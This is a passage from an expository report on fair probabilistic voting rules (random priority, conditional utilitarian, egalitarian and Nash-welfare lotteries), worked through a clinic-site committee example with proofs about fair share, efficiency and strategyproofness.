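- If j was supporting one of the outcomes whose count goes up, that outcome now beats all the unchanged ones on j's ballot. All of j's share goes to outcomes the liar dislikes.
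- If j was supporting only outcomes whose count goes down, the liar already liked everything j's share went to and has nothing to gain.
- Otherwise, the outcomes whose count goes down drop out of j's tie, and some whose count goes up may join it. The liar likes those that leave and dislikes those that join, so the fraction of j's share on outcomes the liar likes cannot rise.

If voter 5 leaves d off the ballot to help b, all four sites have two approvals each. Voter 2, whose whole fifth used to go to d, now splits it between c and d. The mixture becomes 0.2 on a, 0.3 on b, 0.2 on c and 0.3 on d. The probability of b triples, but voter 5's chance of getting a liked site drops from 0.7 to 0.6.

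The protection relies on voter 5 liking both sites equally. If voter 5 values b at 1 and d at v, the full ballot gives an expected value of 0.1 + 0.6v and the shortened one 0.3 + 0.3v, so voter 5 does better by leaving off d whenever v is below 2/3. Random dictatorship with rankings is safe for any strength of preference, whereas the conditional utilitarian rule is safe only if people really divide the outcomes into two grades. A voter with more than two grades has to decide which outcomes to approve, and the best choice may depend on how others vote.

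Strict participation follows from a short count. Suppose that before voter i arrives, m of the other n − 1 voters put at least part of their shares on outcomes that i likes. Voter i's utility is then at most m/(n − 1). When i votes, every outcome i likes gains an approval, which breaks the ties in i's favor, so those m voters now put their whole shares on outcomes i likes. With i's own share added, utility is at least (m + 1)/n. The difference between the two bounds is

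(m + 1)/n − m/(n − 1) = (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)),

which is positive unless m = n − 1. In that case i's utility after voting is 1, so i gains unless it was already 1 before. On the committee, voter 4 has utility 0 by staying home, because the others put 3/4 on d and 1/4 on b. By voting, voter 4 gets 0.3, of which 0.2 is their own share. The other 0.1 comes from voter 3, for whom a now ties with b.

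### The highest total that group fair share allows

Group fair share needs no further proof, since the rule builds its mixture from personal parts. Among all the mixtures that meet this standard, the conditional utilitarian rule also has the highest total utility. If s(x) is the number of approvals of x, the sum of the utilities is

the sum of p(x) · s(x) over all outcomes x.

Any mixture that meets group fair share can be split into n parts of size 1/n, one for each voter, so that each part goes only to outcomes its voter likes. The total is therefore highest when each part goes to the liked outcomes with the largest s(x), as it does under the conditional utilitarian rule.

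Brandl and colleagues point out that any improvement on the conditional utilitarian rule must therefore violate group fair share, because a mixture that helps someone and hurts nobody has a higher total. The improvement in the table violates it for voters 3 and 4. They are two fifths of the committee, but the sites that at least one of them likes (a, b and c) now have a combined probability of only 0.3. Each voter still has a 30 percent chance of a site they like, but they now always get one together, so the chance that at least one of them does is smaller. Since nobody is worse off, the problem in this case seems to lie more with the standard than with the improvement.

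The rule does not protect groups much beyond this. Voters 3 and 4 get 3/10 each, less than the average of 2/5 that average fair share guarantees them. The gap can be far larger. Suppose ten voters all like a, and each also likes a different one of the outcomes b₁ to b₁₀. Ten more voters like c and all of b₁ to b₁₀, and two voters like only c. Outcome a has 10 approvals, each b has 11, and c has 12. Each of the first ten voters therefore puts 1/22 on their own b, while the other twelve put their shares on c. The first ten get utility 1/22 each, but would get 10/22 each if they pooled their shares on a. In their work on approximate strategyproofness, Aziz and colleagues list this kind of shortfall as growing in proportion to the number of voters.

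Random priority also meets group fair share, so its total utility cannot be higher than that of the conditional utilitarian rule. Sometimes it is worse for every voter. Aziz and colleagues give an example with six voters, whose ballots are {d, a}, {d, b}, {d, c}, {e, a}, {e, b} and {e, c}. The conditional utilitarian rule puts 1/2 on each of d and e, which gives each voter utility 1/2. Under random priority, a later voter breaks the tie between the first voter's two approved outcomes. If the first voter approves d and the later voter approves e, or the reverse, the later voter picks a, b or c. As a result, a, b and c get 1/9 each, d and e get 1/3 each, and every voter's utility is 4/9.

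Random priority is also efficient less often than the conditional utilitarian rule. It gives every undominated outcome a positive probability, because that outcome's supporters may come first in the order. The conditional utilitarian rule also uses only undominated outcomes, since everyone who approves a dominated outcome also approves the outcome that dominates it, which has more approvals in total. But it may leave some undominated outcomes out. Efficiency depends only on which outcomes have positive probability, and removing outcomes from an efficient mixture cannot make it inefficient, so the conditional utilitarian rule is efficient whenever random priority is.

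### How bad the waste can get

Aziz and colleagues measure waste by asking whether another mixture could multiply everyone's utility by a common factor. If some mixture could double every voter's utility, the chosen one is at most 50 percent efficient. For the conditional utilitarian rule with n ≥ 5 voters, they prove that the efficiency is at least

1/n + (1 − n^(−1/3)) · 3/n^(1/3).

This comes to about 93 percent for five voters, 52 percent for a hundred and 27 percent for a thousand. The measure is lenient because it ignores gains available to only some voters. For example, the committee's mixture scores 100 percent, although voter 1 could have gained without making anyone else worse off.

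Both the guarantee and the worst-case efficiency shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3). In an example with a thousand voters, a hundred all like a, and each of them also likes 90 of the outcomes b₁ to b₉₀₀. Each of the other nine hundred likes one b of their own and ten of the outcomes c₁ to c₉₀₀. Approvals are spread evenly, so every b has 11 and every c has 10. Because of that one extra approval, each of the nine hundred supports their own b, which no one else in that group likes.

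| | Each of the 100 | Each of the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian rule: 0.1 on a, 0.001 on each b | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| Alternative: 2/3 on a, 1/3 spread evenly over the c's | 0.667 | 0.0037 |

The alternative multiplies everyone's chances by at least 3.5. Approval counts are a poor guide for the rule here, because the extra support for the b's comes from people who will not assign their shares to the b's.

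Random priority can do much worse, with efficiency only of order ln(n)/n in cases constructed by Aziz and colleagues. For example, a thousand voters might be split into two camps of 500, each with one outcome that the whole camp likes. For every possible set of nine voters, there is also an outcome that exactly those nine like. The first nine voters in a random order nearly always include members of both camps, so the only outcome all nine like is the one specific to them. Random priority satisfies about 11 voters on average, whereas the conditional utilitarian rule satisfies 500 by choosing each camp's outcome with probability 1/2.

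This example needs more than 10²¹ outcomes, so it is not a guide to ordinary decisions. But it shows that random priority has no guarantee comparable to that of the conditional utilitarian rule. Moulin still listed random priority's exact worst case as an open question in 2024, though it must lie in a fairly narrow range. Every voter has a utility of at least 1/n under random priority, and no mixture can give anyone more than 1, so the rule's efficiency is at least 1/n.

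The two rules also differ in how hard their probabilities are to compute. The conditional utilitarian rule requires only counting the approvals and finding the largest count on each ballot, so the work grows polynomially with the numbers of voters and outcomes. Random priority averages over n! orders, already more than 3.6 million for ten voters. Haris Aziz, Felix Brandt and Markus Brill proved in 2013 that computing its probabilities exactly is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult puzzle. Unless P = NP, no method can do this quickly in every case. In the experiments for *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues left out random priority for 15 and 20 voters because the calculation was too slow.

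A group running a single lottery can draw one order of voters and follow it without knowing the probabilities. A group dividing a budget or a broadcasting schedule needs to know them. It could estimate them by averaging over many random orders, but the estimates are unreliable for outcomes with very small shares.

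## The egalitarian and Nash-welfare lotteries

Random priority and the conditional utilitarian rule can both waste probability because they build the mixture from parts that different voters control. A rule can avoid this waste by comparing whole mixtures and picking the best on a measure that improves whenever one voter gains and nobody loses. Total utility is such a measure, but maximizing it may leave some voters with nothing. The egalitarian rule and the Nash-welfare lottery use measures that prevent this.

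### Raising the lowest utility

The egalitarian rule chooses the mixture that makes the lowest utility as high as possible. If several mixtures tie, it makes the next lowest utility as high as possible, and so on.

On the clinic committee, the first step alone determines the lottery. Voter 1 likes only d, and voter 3 likes only a and b, so their utilities sum to at most 1 and the lowest utility is at most 1/2. For the lowest utility to reach 1/2, d must have probability at least 1/2, and so must a and b together, so c has probability 0. Voter 4 likes a and c, so a must then have probability at least 1/2. The lottery is therefore a = d = 1/2, and all five voters have utility 1/2.

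The rule is efficient, because a change that helped one voter and hurt nobody would improve the list. It also meets individual fair share, because some mixture always meets it and the rule picks a mixture with the highest possible minimum utility.

But the size of a group makes no difference. If sixty voters like only x and forty like only y, each outcome gets 1/2, and the same happens with ninety-nine voters against one. A voter who copies an existing ballot only repeats a number already on the list, which never changes how two mixtures compare. Aziz and colleagues call this clone invariance, and Moulin calls it a "fatal flaw". The rule violates unanimous fair share, and it also violates strict participation, since the copying voter gains nothing by voting.

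A camp can gain by disagreeing. In the earlier example with three voters, the outcomes that two of them like get 2/3 of the probability in total when those voters like different outcomes, but only 1/2 when they like the same one. Aziz and colleagues still see a use for the rule where a group is comfortable treating like-minded people as one person, as when a club must offer all its members some important training.

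### Maximizing the product

The Nash-welfare lottery is the mixture that maximizes the product of the utilities,

u₁(p) · u₂(p) · … · uₙ(p),

or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. If anyone has utility 0, the product is 0, so the rule gives everyone a positive chance. Logarithms measure proportional gains, so raising one voter from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8. This favors people who have little. But every voter adds a term of their own, so numbers count too. With sixty voters for x and forty for y, the product is p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰, which is largest at p = 0.6.

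In the committee example, the utilitarian choice of d makes the product of the members' utilities 0. The conditional utilitarian rule gives a product of 0.0265, and the egalitarian rule gives 0.0313. The mixture with 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, identified earlier using average fair share, gives the maximum, 0.0346.

A voter who likes every outcome multiplies the Nash product by 1, so including such voters doesn't change the lottery. With three voters for x, two for y and five for both, x gets probability 3/5 whether or not the last five are counted.

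In polarized societies, maximizing the product of utilities also gives decentralization in its full, proportional form. If camp k has n_k members and its outcomes have total probability λ_k, each member's utility is λ_k times what it would be if the camp had all the probability. The best totals therefore maximize the product of the λ_k, each raised to the power n_k, which gives λ_k = n_k/n. Within its total, each camp gets the mixture it would have had on its own.

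### The optimality condition

Nearly everything known about the Nash-welfare lottery follows from one inequality. Let p be such a lottery, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and move a small fraction ε of all the probability to outcome x. A supporter of x goes from uᵢ to (1 − ε)uᵢ + ε, which raises the logarithm by about ε(1/uᵢ − 1). Everyone else goes from uᵢ to (1 − ε)uᵢ, which lowers it by about ε. The sum of the logarithms therefore changes by about

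ε · (the sum of 1/uᵢ over all supporters of x, minus n).

Since p is already the best mixture, this change cannot be positive. So for every outcome x,

the sum of 1/uᵢ over all supporters of x ≤ n.

If x has positive probability, the two sides are equal. Voter i adds 1/uᵢ to the sum for each outcome they like, and those outcomes have total probability uᵢ. Each voter therefore adds exactly 1 to the average of these sums weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, so the average is n. Since no sum exceeds n, every sum with positive weight must equal n.

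The condition is also sufficient. Averaging the same sums with the probabilities of any other mixture q gives the ratio bound:

the sum of uᵢ(q)/uᵢ over all voters ≤ n.

So the average ratio is at most 1. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their average, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1, and q cannot have a larger product than p. The two products are equal only if every ratio is 1. All Nash-welfare lotteries for the same ballots therefore give each voter the same utility, even if the probabilities differ. For example, if four voters have the ballots {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, a coin toss between a and b is one Nash-welfare lottery, and a coin toss between c and d is another.

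For the committee's mixture of 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, the reciprocals of the utilities are 5/3 for voters 1, 2 and 5, and 5/2 for voters 3 and 4.

| Site | Supporters | Sum of 1/uᵢ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 4 | 5/2 + 5/2 = 5 | 2/5 |
| b | 3, 5 | 5/2 + 5/3 = 25/6 | 0 |
| c | 2, 4 | 5/3 + 5/2 = 25/6 | 0 |
| d | 1, 2, 5 | 5/3 + 5/3 + 5/3 = 5 | 3/5 |

No site's sum exceeds 5, and every site with positive probability has a sum of exactly 5. Under the egalitarian mixture, every reciprocal is 2, so the sum is 6 for d and 4 for a. Moving some probability from a to d would therefore raise the product.

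In *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, Kroer and Peters (2025) call the condition proportional fairness, a term from research on sharing bandwidth in computer networks.

### Why groups get their fair share

Average fair share concerns a group S whose members all like some outcome x. They are all supporters of x, so the sum of 1/uᵢ over the group is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

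(the sum of uᵢ over S) · (the sum of 1/uᵢ over S) ≥ |S|².

(Multiplying out the left side gives a 1 for each member and a term uᵢ/uⱼ + uⱼ/uᵢ for each pair, which is at least 2.) The group's utilities therefore sum to at least |S|²/n, so their average is at least |S|/n.

To prove core fair share, suppose a group S has an objection. Then some mixture q satisfies (|S|/n) · uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ for every member of S, strictly for at least one. Each member's ratio uᵢ(q)/uᵢ is therefore at least n/|S|, and at least one is larger, so the ratios of the |S| members alone sum to more than n. This contradicts the ratio bound, so no group has an objection.

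Aziz and colleagues also get a guarantee for groups with no common outcome. Combining the ratio bound with Cauchy–Schwarz shows that the utilities of any group S sum to at least

(1/n) · (the sum of √uᵢ(q) over S)²

for every mixture q. Take the earlier example with ballots {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c}, where average fair share gave the first three voters no protection as a group. Setting q to a coin toss between a and b guarantees them a total of about 1.46. The unfair mixture in that example gave them 1.4, while the Nash-welfare lottery, with 3/8 on a, 3/8 on b and 1/4 on c, gives them 1.5.

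### Personal parts and repeated adjustment

The optimality condition also shows how to split the lottery into personal parts. Let voter i assign to each liked outcome x the amount

p(x) / (n · uᵢ).

These amounts add up to 1/n for each voter i, because the outcomes that i likes have total probability uᵢ. For each outcome x with positive probability, they add up to p(x), because the values of 1/uᵢ for its supporters sum to n. The Nash-welfare lottery therefore meets group fair share.

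If half of a voter's utility comes from one outcome, half of that voter's part goes to that outcome. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Funding Public Projects* that voters can work out their parts from the published mixture without seeing anyone else's ballot. This is useful when donors keep control of their money and a coordinator can only recommend where to send it.

The split also suggests a way to compute the lottery. The computation starts with any mixture that gives every outcome some probability. In each round, each voter divides their 1/n among the outcomes they like, in proportion to the outcomes' current probabilities, and these shares add up to the new mixture. An outcome's probability grows if its supporters' reciprocals sum to more than n and shrinks if they sum to less. If the committee's voters begin by splitting their parts equally, the computation runs as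 follows.

| Rounds | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

By coincidence, the mixture after one round is the same as random priority's. Every mixture in the table is a sum of personal parts, so group fair share holds even if the group stops early.

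Thomas Cover published this procedure in 1984 for choosing stock portfolios and proved that it converges, but for almost forty years nobody proved how fast. Kroer and Peters show that with m outcomes and an equal split at the start, the average of the logarithms is within ln(m)/t of its maximum after t rounds. Renbo Zhao found the same bound independently in 2023. For the committee, this guarantees that after twenty rounds the geometric mean of the utilities is at least 93 percent of the best possible, and the actual figure is 99.8 percent.

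Their proof treats the personal parts as the unknowns. If bᵢ(x) is the amount voter i assigns to x, then with approval ballots the parts described above maximize

the sum of bᵢ(x) · ln(p(x)/bᵢ(x)) over all voters and the outcomes they like.

The ratio p(x)/bᵢ(x) is large when other voters also put a lot on x, so this objective rewards pooling. Kroer and Peters prove that the round-by-round procedure is mirror descent applied to this problem. Mirror descent is a standard variant of gradient descent, and its convergence speed was already understood.

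A group can often compute only an approximate answer. With the ballots {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {c}, symmetry gives a and b the same probability x, and the product 2x(1 − x)²(1 − 2x) is largest at x = (7 − √17)/16, about 0.18. This number is irrational, so the mixture can't be written exactly as fractions. But checking a proposed mixture takes only one sum per outcome. If no sum exceeds αn, then by the core argument above, no group acting alone could multiply all its members' utilities by more than α. After twenty rounds on the committee, the largest sum is about 5.02, so α is about 1.003.

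### Personal prices

The personal parts can also be read as payments in an imaginary market. In a Lindahl equilibrium, which Duncan Foley defined in 1970 and named after the economist Erik Lindahl, each voter has a budget of 1/n and faces their own price for each outcome. At these prices, every voter chooses to buy the same mixture, whereas people in an ordinary market face common prices and buy different things. The voters' prices must sum to 1, the cost of one unit of probability, for each outcome in the mixture, and may sum to less for other outcomes.

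The Nash-welfare lottery is such an equilibrium if voter i's price is 1/(n · uᵢ) for each liked outcome and zero for the others. On the committee, voters 1, 2 and 5 each pay 1/3 per unit of d, and voters 3 and 4 each pay 1/2 per unit of a. Voter 5's price for b is also 1/3, so a budget of 1/5 buys 3/5 of a unit of liked outcomes however voter 5 divides it among them. The nonzero prices for b are 1/2 for voter 3 and 1/3 for voter 5. Their sum, 5/6, doesn't cover the cost of b, so b has probability zero.

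Conversely, every Lindahl equilibrium is a Nash-welfare lottery. Voters buy only the cheapest of the outcomes they like, and they don't pay for outcomes they dislike. All the liked outcomes in use must therefore cost voter i the same. Since the budget of 1/n buys a total of uᵢ, that price is 1/(n · uᵢ). Liked outcomes not in use cost at least as much. The requirement that prices sum to at most 1 is then the optimality condition divided by n. Brandon Fain, Ashish Goel and Kamesh Munagala proved this equivalence in 2016.

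The equivalence fails if some outcomes have a maximum share, as when a project can use only a limited amount of a budget. In an example equivalent to one from Kroer and Peters, three voters control equal parts of the budget. Voters 1 and 2 share a project that can absorb at most half the budget, and each voter also has a private project. The product is largest when half goes to the shared project and half to voter 3's. But voters 1 and 2 control two thirds of the budget, so they could fill the shared project and put 1/12 on each of their private ones, which would raise both from 1/2 to 7/12. Adding the same limits to the Kroer–Peters problem does give a Lindahl equilibrium, where no group can use its part of the budget to make all its members better off. This settled whether such an equilibrium can be computed efficiently, a question that had been open since 2016.

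### What singles out the product

Many other measures lie between total utility and the lowest utility. A rule could maximize the sum of f(uᵢ) for any increasing function f with diminishing returns. With sixty voters for x and forty for y, x gets a probability of about 69 percent if f is the square root and about 55 percent if f(u) = −1/u.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2002 that only the logarithm meets group fair share, or even unanimous fair share. Suppose the electorate consists of three camps, each liking a single outcome, and two of them make up fractions s and t of the voters. Unanimous fair share requires their outcomes to have probabilities s and t. If that mixture maximizes the sum, moving a little probability from one outcome to the other must bring no gain, so

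s · f′(s) = t · f′(t).

The third camp can have any size, so this holds for all fractions s and t that sum to less than 1. Therefore t · f′(t) is constant, which means f is the logarithm, up to a constant factor and an added constant.

This result covers only rules that maximize a sum. In a 2014 working paper about weighing the opinions of experts, Ani Guerdjikova and Klaus Nehring characterized the Nash-welfare lottery without assuming that the rule maximizes anything. Brandl and colleagues summarize their conditions, which only this rule satisfies together:

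- Any blend of two mixtures that the rule allows is also allowed.
- The result varies continuously with the electorate.
- If two separate electorates would choose the same mixture, so does the combined electorate (reinforcement).
- A dominated outcome gets probability zero.
- Deleting an outcome with probability zero changes nothing.
- If every voter likes only one outcome, each outcome gets its supporters' fraction of the electorate.

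The last condition already excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. The Nash-welfare lottery satisfies reinforcement because, if a mixture meets the optimality condition in each of two electorates, adding the two inequalities for each outcome shows that it also meets the condition in the combined electorate. The list is most persuasive to someone who accepts reinforcement, since the other conditions are milder.

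### A reason to contribute

Strict participation guarantees that voting brings some gain, but not how much. In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl and colleagues prove a stronger result for people who pay into a common fund. Their version of the rule raises each person's utility to the power of that person's contribution before multiplying. If someone pays in an extra amount, spending on the projects they like rises by at least that amount. For equal votes, if voter i would have utility vᵢ by staying home, voting guarantees

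uᵢ ≥ 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · vᵢ.

So voter i's own part goes entirely to outcomes i likes, and the other voters' parts are at least as useful to i as before. The proof finds a lower bound on how fast i's utility rises at each point as i's contribution grows from zero, then adds up these increases.

If voter 4 did not vote, the committee's Nash-welfare lottery would put 1/3 on b and 2/3 on d, neither of which voter 4 likes. The theorem guarantees voter 4 at least a 1/5 chance of a liked outcome by voting, but voter 4 gets 2/5 because voter 3's share moves from b to a.

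Brandl and colleagues motivate their work with an Italian program that lets taxpayers direct half a percent of their income tax to an organization they choose. More than ten million people used it in 2017. If taxpayers could approve several organizations, better coordination could help everyone, but under a utilitarian rule people who dislike the most popular organization would have little reason to take part. The conditional utilitarian rule gives the same incentive to contribute as the Nash-welfare lottery, but it is not efficient. Brandl and colleagues know of no rule other than the Nash-welfare lottery that is efficient and gives this incentive for any number of projects, though they could not prove that none exists.

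Despite the theorem, a voter can gain by hiding support for a popular outcome, although Aziz and colleagues show that under the Nash-welfare lottery, lying can at most double a voter's utility.

### When an extra approval lowers an outcome's probability

A rule is monotonic if an outcome never loses probability when one more voter approves it and no other ballot changes. The Nash-welfare lottery fails this test. In their work on distribution rules, Brandl and colleagues give an example with nine voters and four outcomes, the smallest possible. The following ballots produce the probabilities they report: {w}, {w, x}, {w, y}, {x, z} twice, {y, z} twice and {x, y, z} twice. When the first voter also approves z, z loses probability.

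| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 66.7% |
| After | 17.1% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 65.8% |

Outcome z loses almost a percentage point of probability when it gains a seventh supporter. The first voter previously depended on w for a utility of 1/3. Adding z to the ballot raises that utility to 0.83, so its reciprocal falls from 3 to about 1.2 and much less probability goes to w. This hurts the voters with ballots {w, x} and {w, y}. Giving some probability to x and y makes up for part of their loss and only slightly reduces the utility of z's supporters, because each of the original six also likes x or y.

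All six end up better off, with utilities of 0.74 or 0.83 instead of 0.67. The defect therefore matters less to voters than to anyone with a stake in the outcome, such as a charity that campaigns for approvals and loses money when it gains one. Brandl and colleagues also report finding no large violations, but they do not prove that none can occur.

The payment-schemes paper, *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent* (2024), notes that merging electorates can have a similar effect. Suppose one electorate has the ballots {a, b}, {a}, {c} and {c}, and another has {a} and {b}. Outcome a gets 1/2 in each, but only 4/9 when all six vote together. The second electorate adds a voter who likes only b, so b now gets some probability, and the voter who likes both a and b no longer depends on a alone. Reinforcement doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if the two electorates choose the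 same whole mixture.

Brandl and colleagues also offer a monotonic alternative, the sequential utilitarian rule, which is efficient and meets group fair share. Every voter starts with weight 1, and those who like a top-scoring outcome assign their parts to it. The rule then raises the weights of the remaining voters until another outcome reaches the top score, and repeats this until all parts are assigned. On the committee, voters 1, 2 and 5 assign their parts to d, which has a score of 3. When the weights of voters 3 and 4 reach 1.5, outcome a also scores 3 and gets their parts, which gives the same result as the Nash-welfare lottery. The two rules can differ elsewhere, and monotonicity comes with drawbacks. Under the sequential rule, a voter can sometimes do better by not voting, though the smallest known case has 45 voters. Groups with a common liked outcome can also fall short of average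 fair share by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of voters.

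## The conflict between fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness

None of the rules described so far combines efficiency, strategyproofness and positive share. The utilitarian rule does not guarantee positive share, the conditional utilitarian rule is not efficient, and the egalitarian rule and the Nash-welfare lottery are not strategyproof.

In 2005 Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that, with at least five voters and 17 outcomes, no rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike can be efficient and strategyproof and also meet individual fair share. They conjectured that even positive share is incompatible with efficiency and strategyproofness, but could not tell whether the equal treatment of voters and outcomes was essential to their result. Brandl and colleagues settled both questions in 2021 by proving that, with at least six voters and four outcomes, no rule, even one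 that treats voters or outcomes unequally, is efficient and strategyproof and gives every voter a positive share, however small.

### A proof with five voters

If the rule must treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, five voters and four outcomes are enough to prove the conflict, and Brandl and colleagues give a short proof. It uses the clinic committee, except that voter 3 likes a and d but can falsely report liking a and b.

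| | True ballots | Ballots if voter 3 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | {d} | {d} |
| Voter 2 | {c, d} | {c, d} |
| Voter 3 | {a, d} | {a, b} |
| Voter 4 | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| Voter 5 | {b, d} | {b, d} |

On the true ballots, swapping the names of a and c only exchanges the ballots of voters 2 and 3. A rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike must therefore give a and c the same probability. Voter 4 likes only these two and needs a positive share, so both probabilities are above zero. Voter 3 dislikes c, so voter 3's utility is below 1.

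If voter 3 lies, the ballots are those of the original committee, where b and c play the same role because swapping them exchanges voter 2 with voter 5 and voter 3 with voter 4. So b and c have the same probability. That probability must be zero, because b and c are the wasteful pair and an efficient rule can't use both. All the probability is then on a and d, the two sites voter 3 likes. The lie has raised voter 3's utility from below 1 to 1, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

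Every rule in this report has to give way somewhere in this example. The middle columns show voter 3's true utility.

| Rule | Honest ballot | False ballot | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | Voter 4 gets nothing |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.90 | 0.80 | After the lie, b and c each keep 0.10 |
| Egalitarian | 0.75 | 1 | Lying pays |
| Nash-welfare lottery | 0.87 | 1 | Lying pays |

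The conflict can occur only with at least five voters and four outcomes. In smaller cases, the conditional utilitarian rule is efficient and so meets all three standards. The same is true whenever the outcomes lie on a line and each voter likes an unbroken stretch of it. A club choosing a meeting time may therefore never face the conflict.

### A computer search without the symmetry assumptions

The short proof relies on symmetry at both steps, so it doesn't cover rules that give the chair more weight or break ties in favor of a default site. Such rules might not give a and c equal probabilities. To cover them too, Brandl and colleagues turned the question into a problem for a computer to solve.

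With four outcomes there are 15 possible ballots, so six voters can vote in 15⁶ ways, or about 11.4 million. For each of these, a rule could choose any of infinitely many mixtures. But efficiency and positive share depend only on which outcomes have positive probability, and there are only 15 possible sets of those. Strategyproofness does depend on the exact probabilities, so the proof replaces it with a weaker condition, under which a lie succeeds only if it raises a voter's utility from zero to a positive number, or from below 1 to exactly 1. Every strategyproof rule satisfies this condition, so an impossibility proved with it is stronger than one proved with full strategyproofness. The problem then becomes a large set of yes-or-no constraints, and a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy such constraints, can show that none exists.

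The resulting proof uses 386 collections of ballots, each differing from its neighbor in a single ballot. It starts from {x}, {y}, {v, x}, {v, y}, {w, x} and {w, y}. Positive share for the first two voters requires x and y to have positive probability. Efficiency requires at least one of v and w to have probability zero, since otherwise moving probability from both to x and y would help the first two voters and hurt nobody.

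Suppose w has probability zero, and change the third voter's ballot from {v, x} to {v, x, y}. If the rule now gave w any probability, a voter who truly liked v, x and y could submit the old ballot instead and get utility 1. So w must still have probability zero. Each later step uses a fact like this about one collection of ballots to derive another about the next. After 191 collections, the chain returns to the first one and contradicts the assumption that w has probability zero there. A second chain rules out the case in which w has positive probability.

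Unequal voting weights, default options and fixed orders for breaking ties therefore don't help. Any proposal has to weaken at least one of the three standards, and most weaken strategyproofness.

### Excluding people from what they claim to dislike

The simplest example of a voter gaining by lying under the egalitarian rule has three voters, with ballots {x, y}, {y} and {z}. Outcome y dominates x, so the rule gives y and z probability 1/2 each. If the first voter reports only {x}, no two ballots overlap, and the rule gives each outcome probability 1/3. The first voter likes both x and y, so the lie raises their utility from 1/2 to 2/3.

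The lie works because the voter still enjoys y after denying any interest in it. Sometimes a group can prevent that. As Aziz and colleagues point out in *Fair mixing*, a club can keep members out of a meeting they said they couldn't attend, and a cable company can block channels, though a station broadcasting over the air can't. Under exclusion the liar above gets only 1/3. A rule is excludable strategyproof if no lie pays under these terms:

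uᵢ(f(A)) ≥ the total probability that f(A₋ᵢ, A′ᵢ) gives to outcomes on both Aᵢ and A′ᵢ.

The egalitarian rule meets this condition, is efficient and satisfies individual fair share, so the impossibility no longer holds. The proof compares a ballot with a longer one that contains it, and establishes two facts about the voter who submits them.

- Counted by the ballot submitted, the voter's utility is at least as high with the longer ballot. Hiding a liked outcome therefore can't pay if the voter also loses access to it.
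- Counted by the shorter ballot, the voter's utility is no higher with the longer one. Adding disliked outcomes therefore can't pay either. A padded ballot makes the voter look better off than they are, and the rule raises the lowest utilities first.

This solution requires excluding people from outcomes they did not approve, which is often impractical or impossible. A town would be unlikely to turn patients away from its only clinic because they had not approved its site, and many shared outcomes, such as a law, apply to everyone. The egalitarian rule also ignores the size of groups. Aziz and colleagues leave open whether an efficient, excludable strategyproof rule can meet unanimous fair share or strict participation.

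The Nash-welfare lottery fails even this weaker standard. In an example with 36 voters and outcomes w, x, y and z, one of the four voters who like only w also ticks x. The probability of x rises from 8.8 to 13.9 percent, mostly at the expense of y and z. This hurts fourteen voters who like only w and either y or z, so giving more probability to w now raises the product of utilities by more. As a result, w rises from 41.6 to 41.8 percent. Exclusion doesn't prevent this lie, because the liar never wanted x. The gain is tiny, but the same kind of lie can work under every rule that maximizes a sum of f(uᵢ) with strictly diminishing returns. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which are the two extremes, are not open to it.

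Restricting how voters can lie doesn't help much either. Brandl and colleagues report that if voters can lie only by leaving out outcomes they like, the impossibility still holds for rules that treat all voters equally and all outcomes equally. If voters can lie only by adding outcomes they dislike, they can't gain by doing so under the egalitarian rule, but nobody knows whether an efficient rule with this property can also meet group fair share.

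### Monotonic rules

Monotonicity is another weakened form of strategyproofness. It requires that an outcome never lose probability when it gains an approval. Strategyproofness implies monotonicity. Suppose a voter adds x to the ballot B. If B is the honest ballot, strategyproofness implies that adding x can't raise the total probability of the outcomes in B. If B plus x is the honest ballot, adding x can't lower the total probability of B and x together. Strategyproofness covers both cases, so the probability of x can't fall.

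The sequential utilitarian rule from the previous section satisfies monotonicity, efficiency and group fair share, so the impossibility disappears again. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proposed it in 2002 as the "fair utilitarian rule", and Brandl and colleagues later rediscovered it.

The maximum payment rule, which Pietro Speroni di Fenizio and Daniele Gewurz introduced, is simpler. Each voter controls 1/n of the probability. The rule finds the outcome with the most approvals, using a fixed order to break ties, and all its supporters put their shares on it. It then removes that outcome and those voters, and repeats the process with the remaining voters. On the clinic committee, voters 1, 2 and 5 put 3/5 on d, and voters 3 and 4 then put 2/5 on a. This mixture, which can be worked out by hand, also maximizes the product of utilities.

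The maximum payment rule is monotonic, meets group fair share, and guarantees every group with a commonly liked outcome at least half of what average fair share requires, but it is not always efficient. In their work on payment schemes, Aziz and colleagues place it in a wider family of rules under which voters assign their parts to one outcome after another. Only one other rule in the family is monotonic, and it does poorly on average fair share. No rule in the family can guarantee more than two thirds of average fair share.

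But monotonicity offers little protection against lies. Suppose that of a hundred voters, three approve {x, y}, 48 approve {x, z}, 47 approve only y and two approve only z. Outcome x has the most approvals, 51, so the maximum payment rule gives it 51 percent. The remaining voters give y 47 percent and z 2 percent. Now suppose one of the two voters who like only z also approves y. Outcomes x and y tie at 51 approvals. If the fixed order favors y, then y gets 51 percent, and the 49 remaining voters all approve z, which gets 49 percent. The lie raises the voter's utility from 0.02 to 0.49.

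### The incentive ratio

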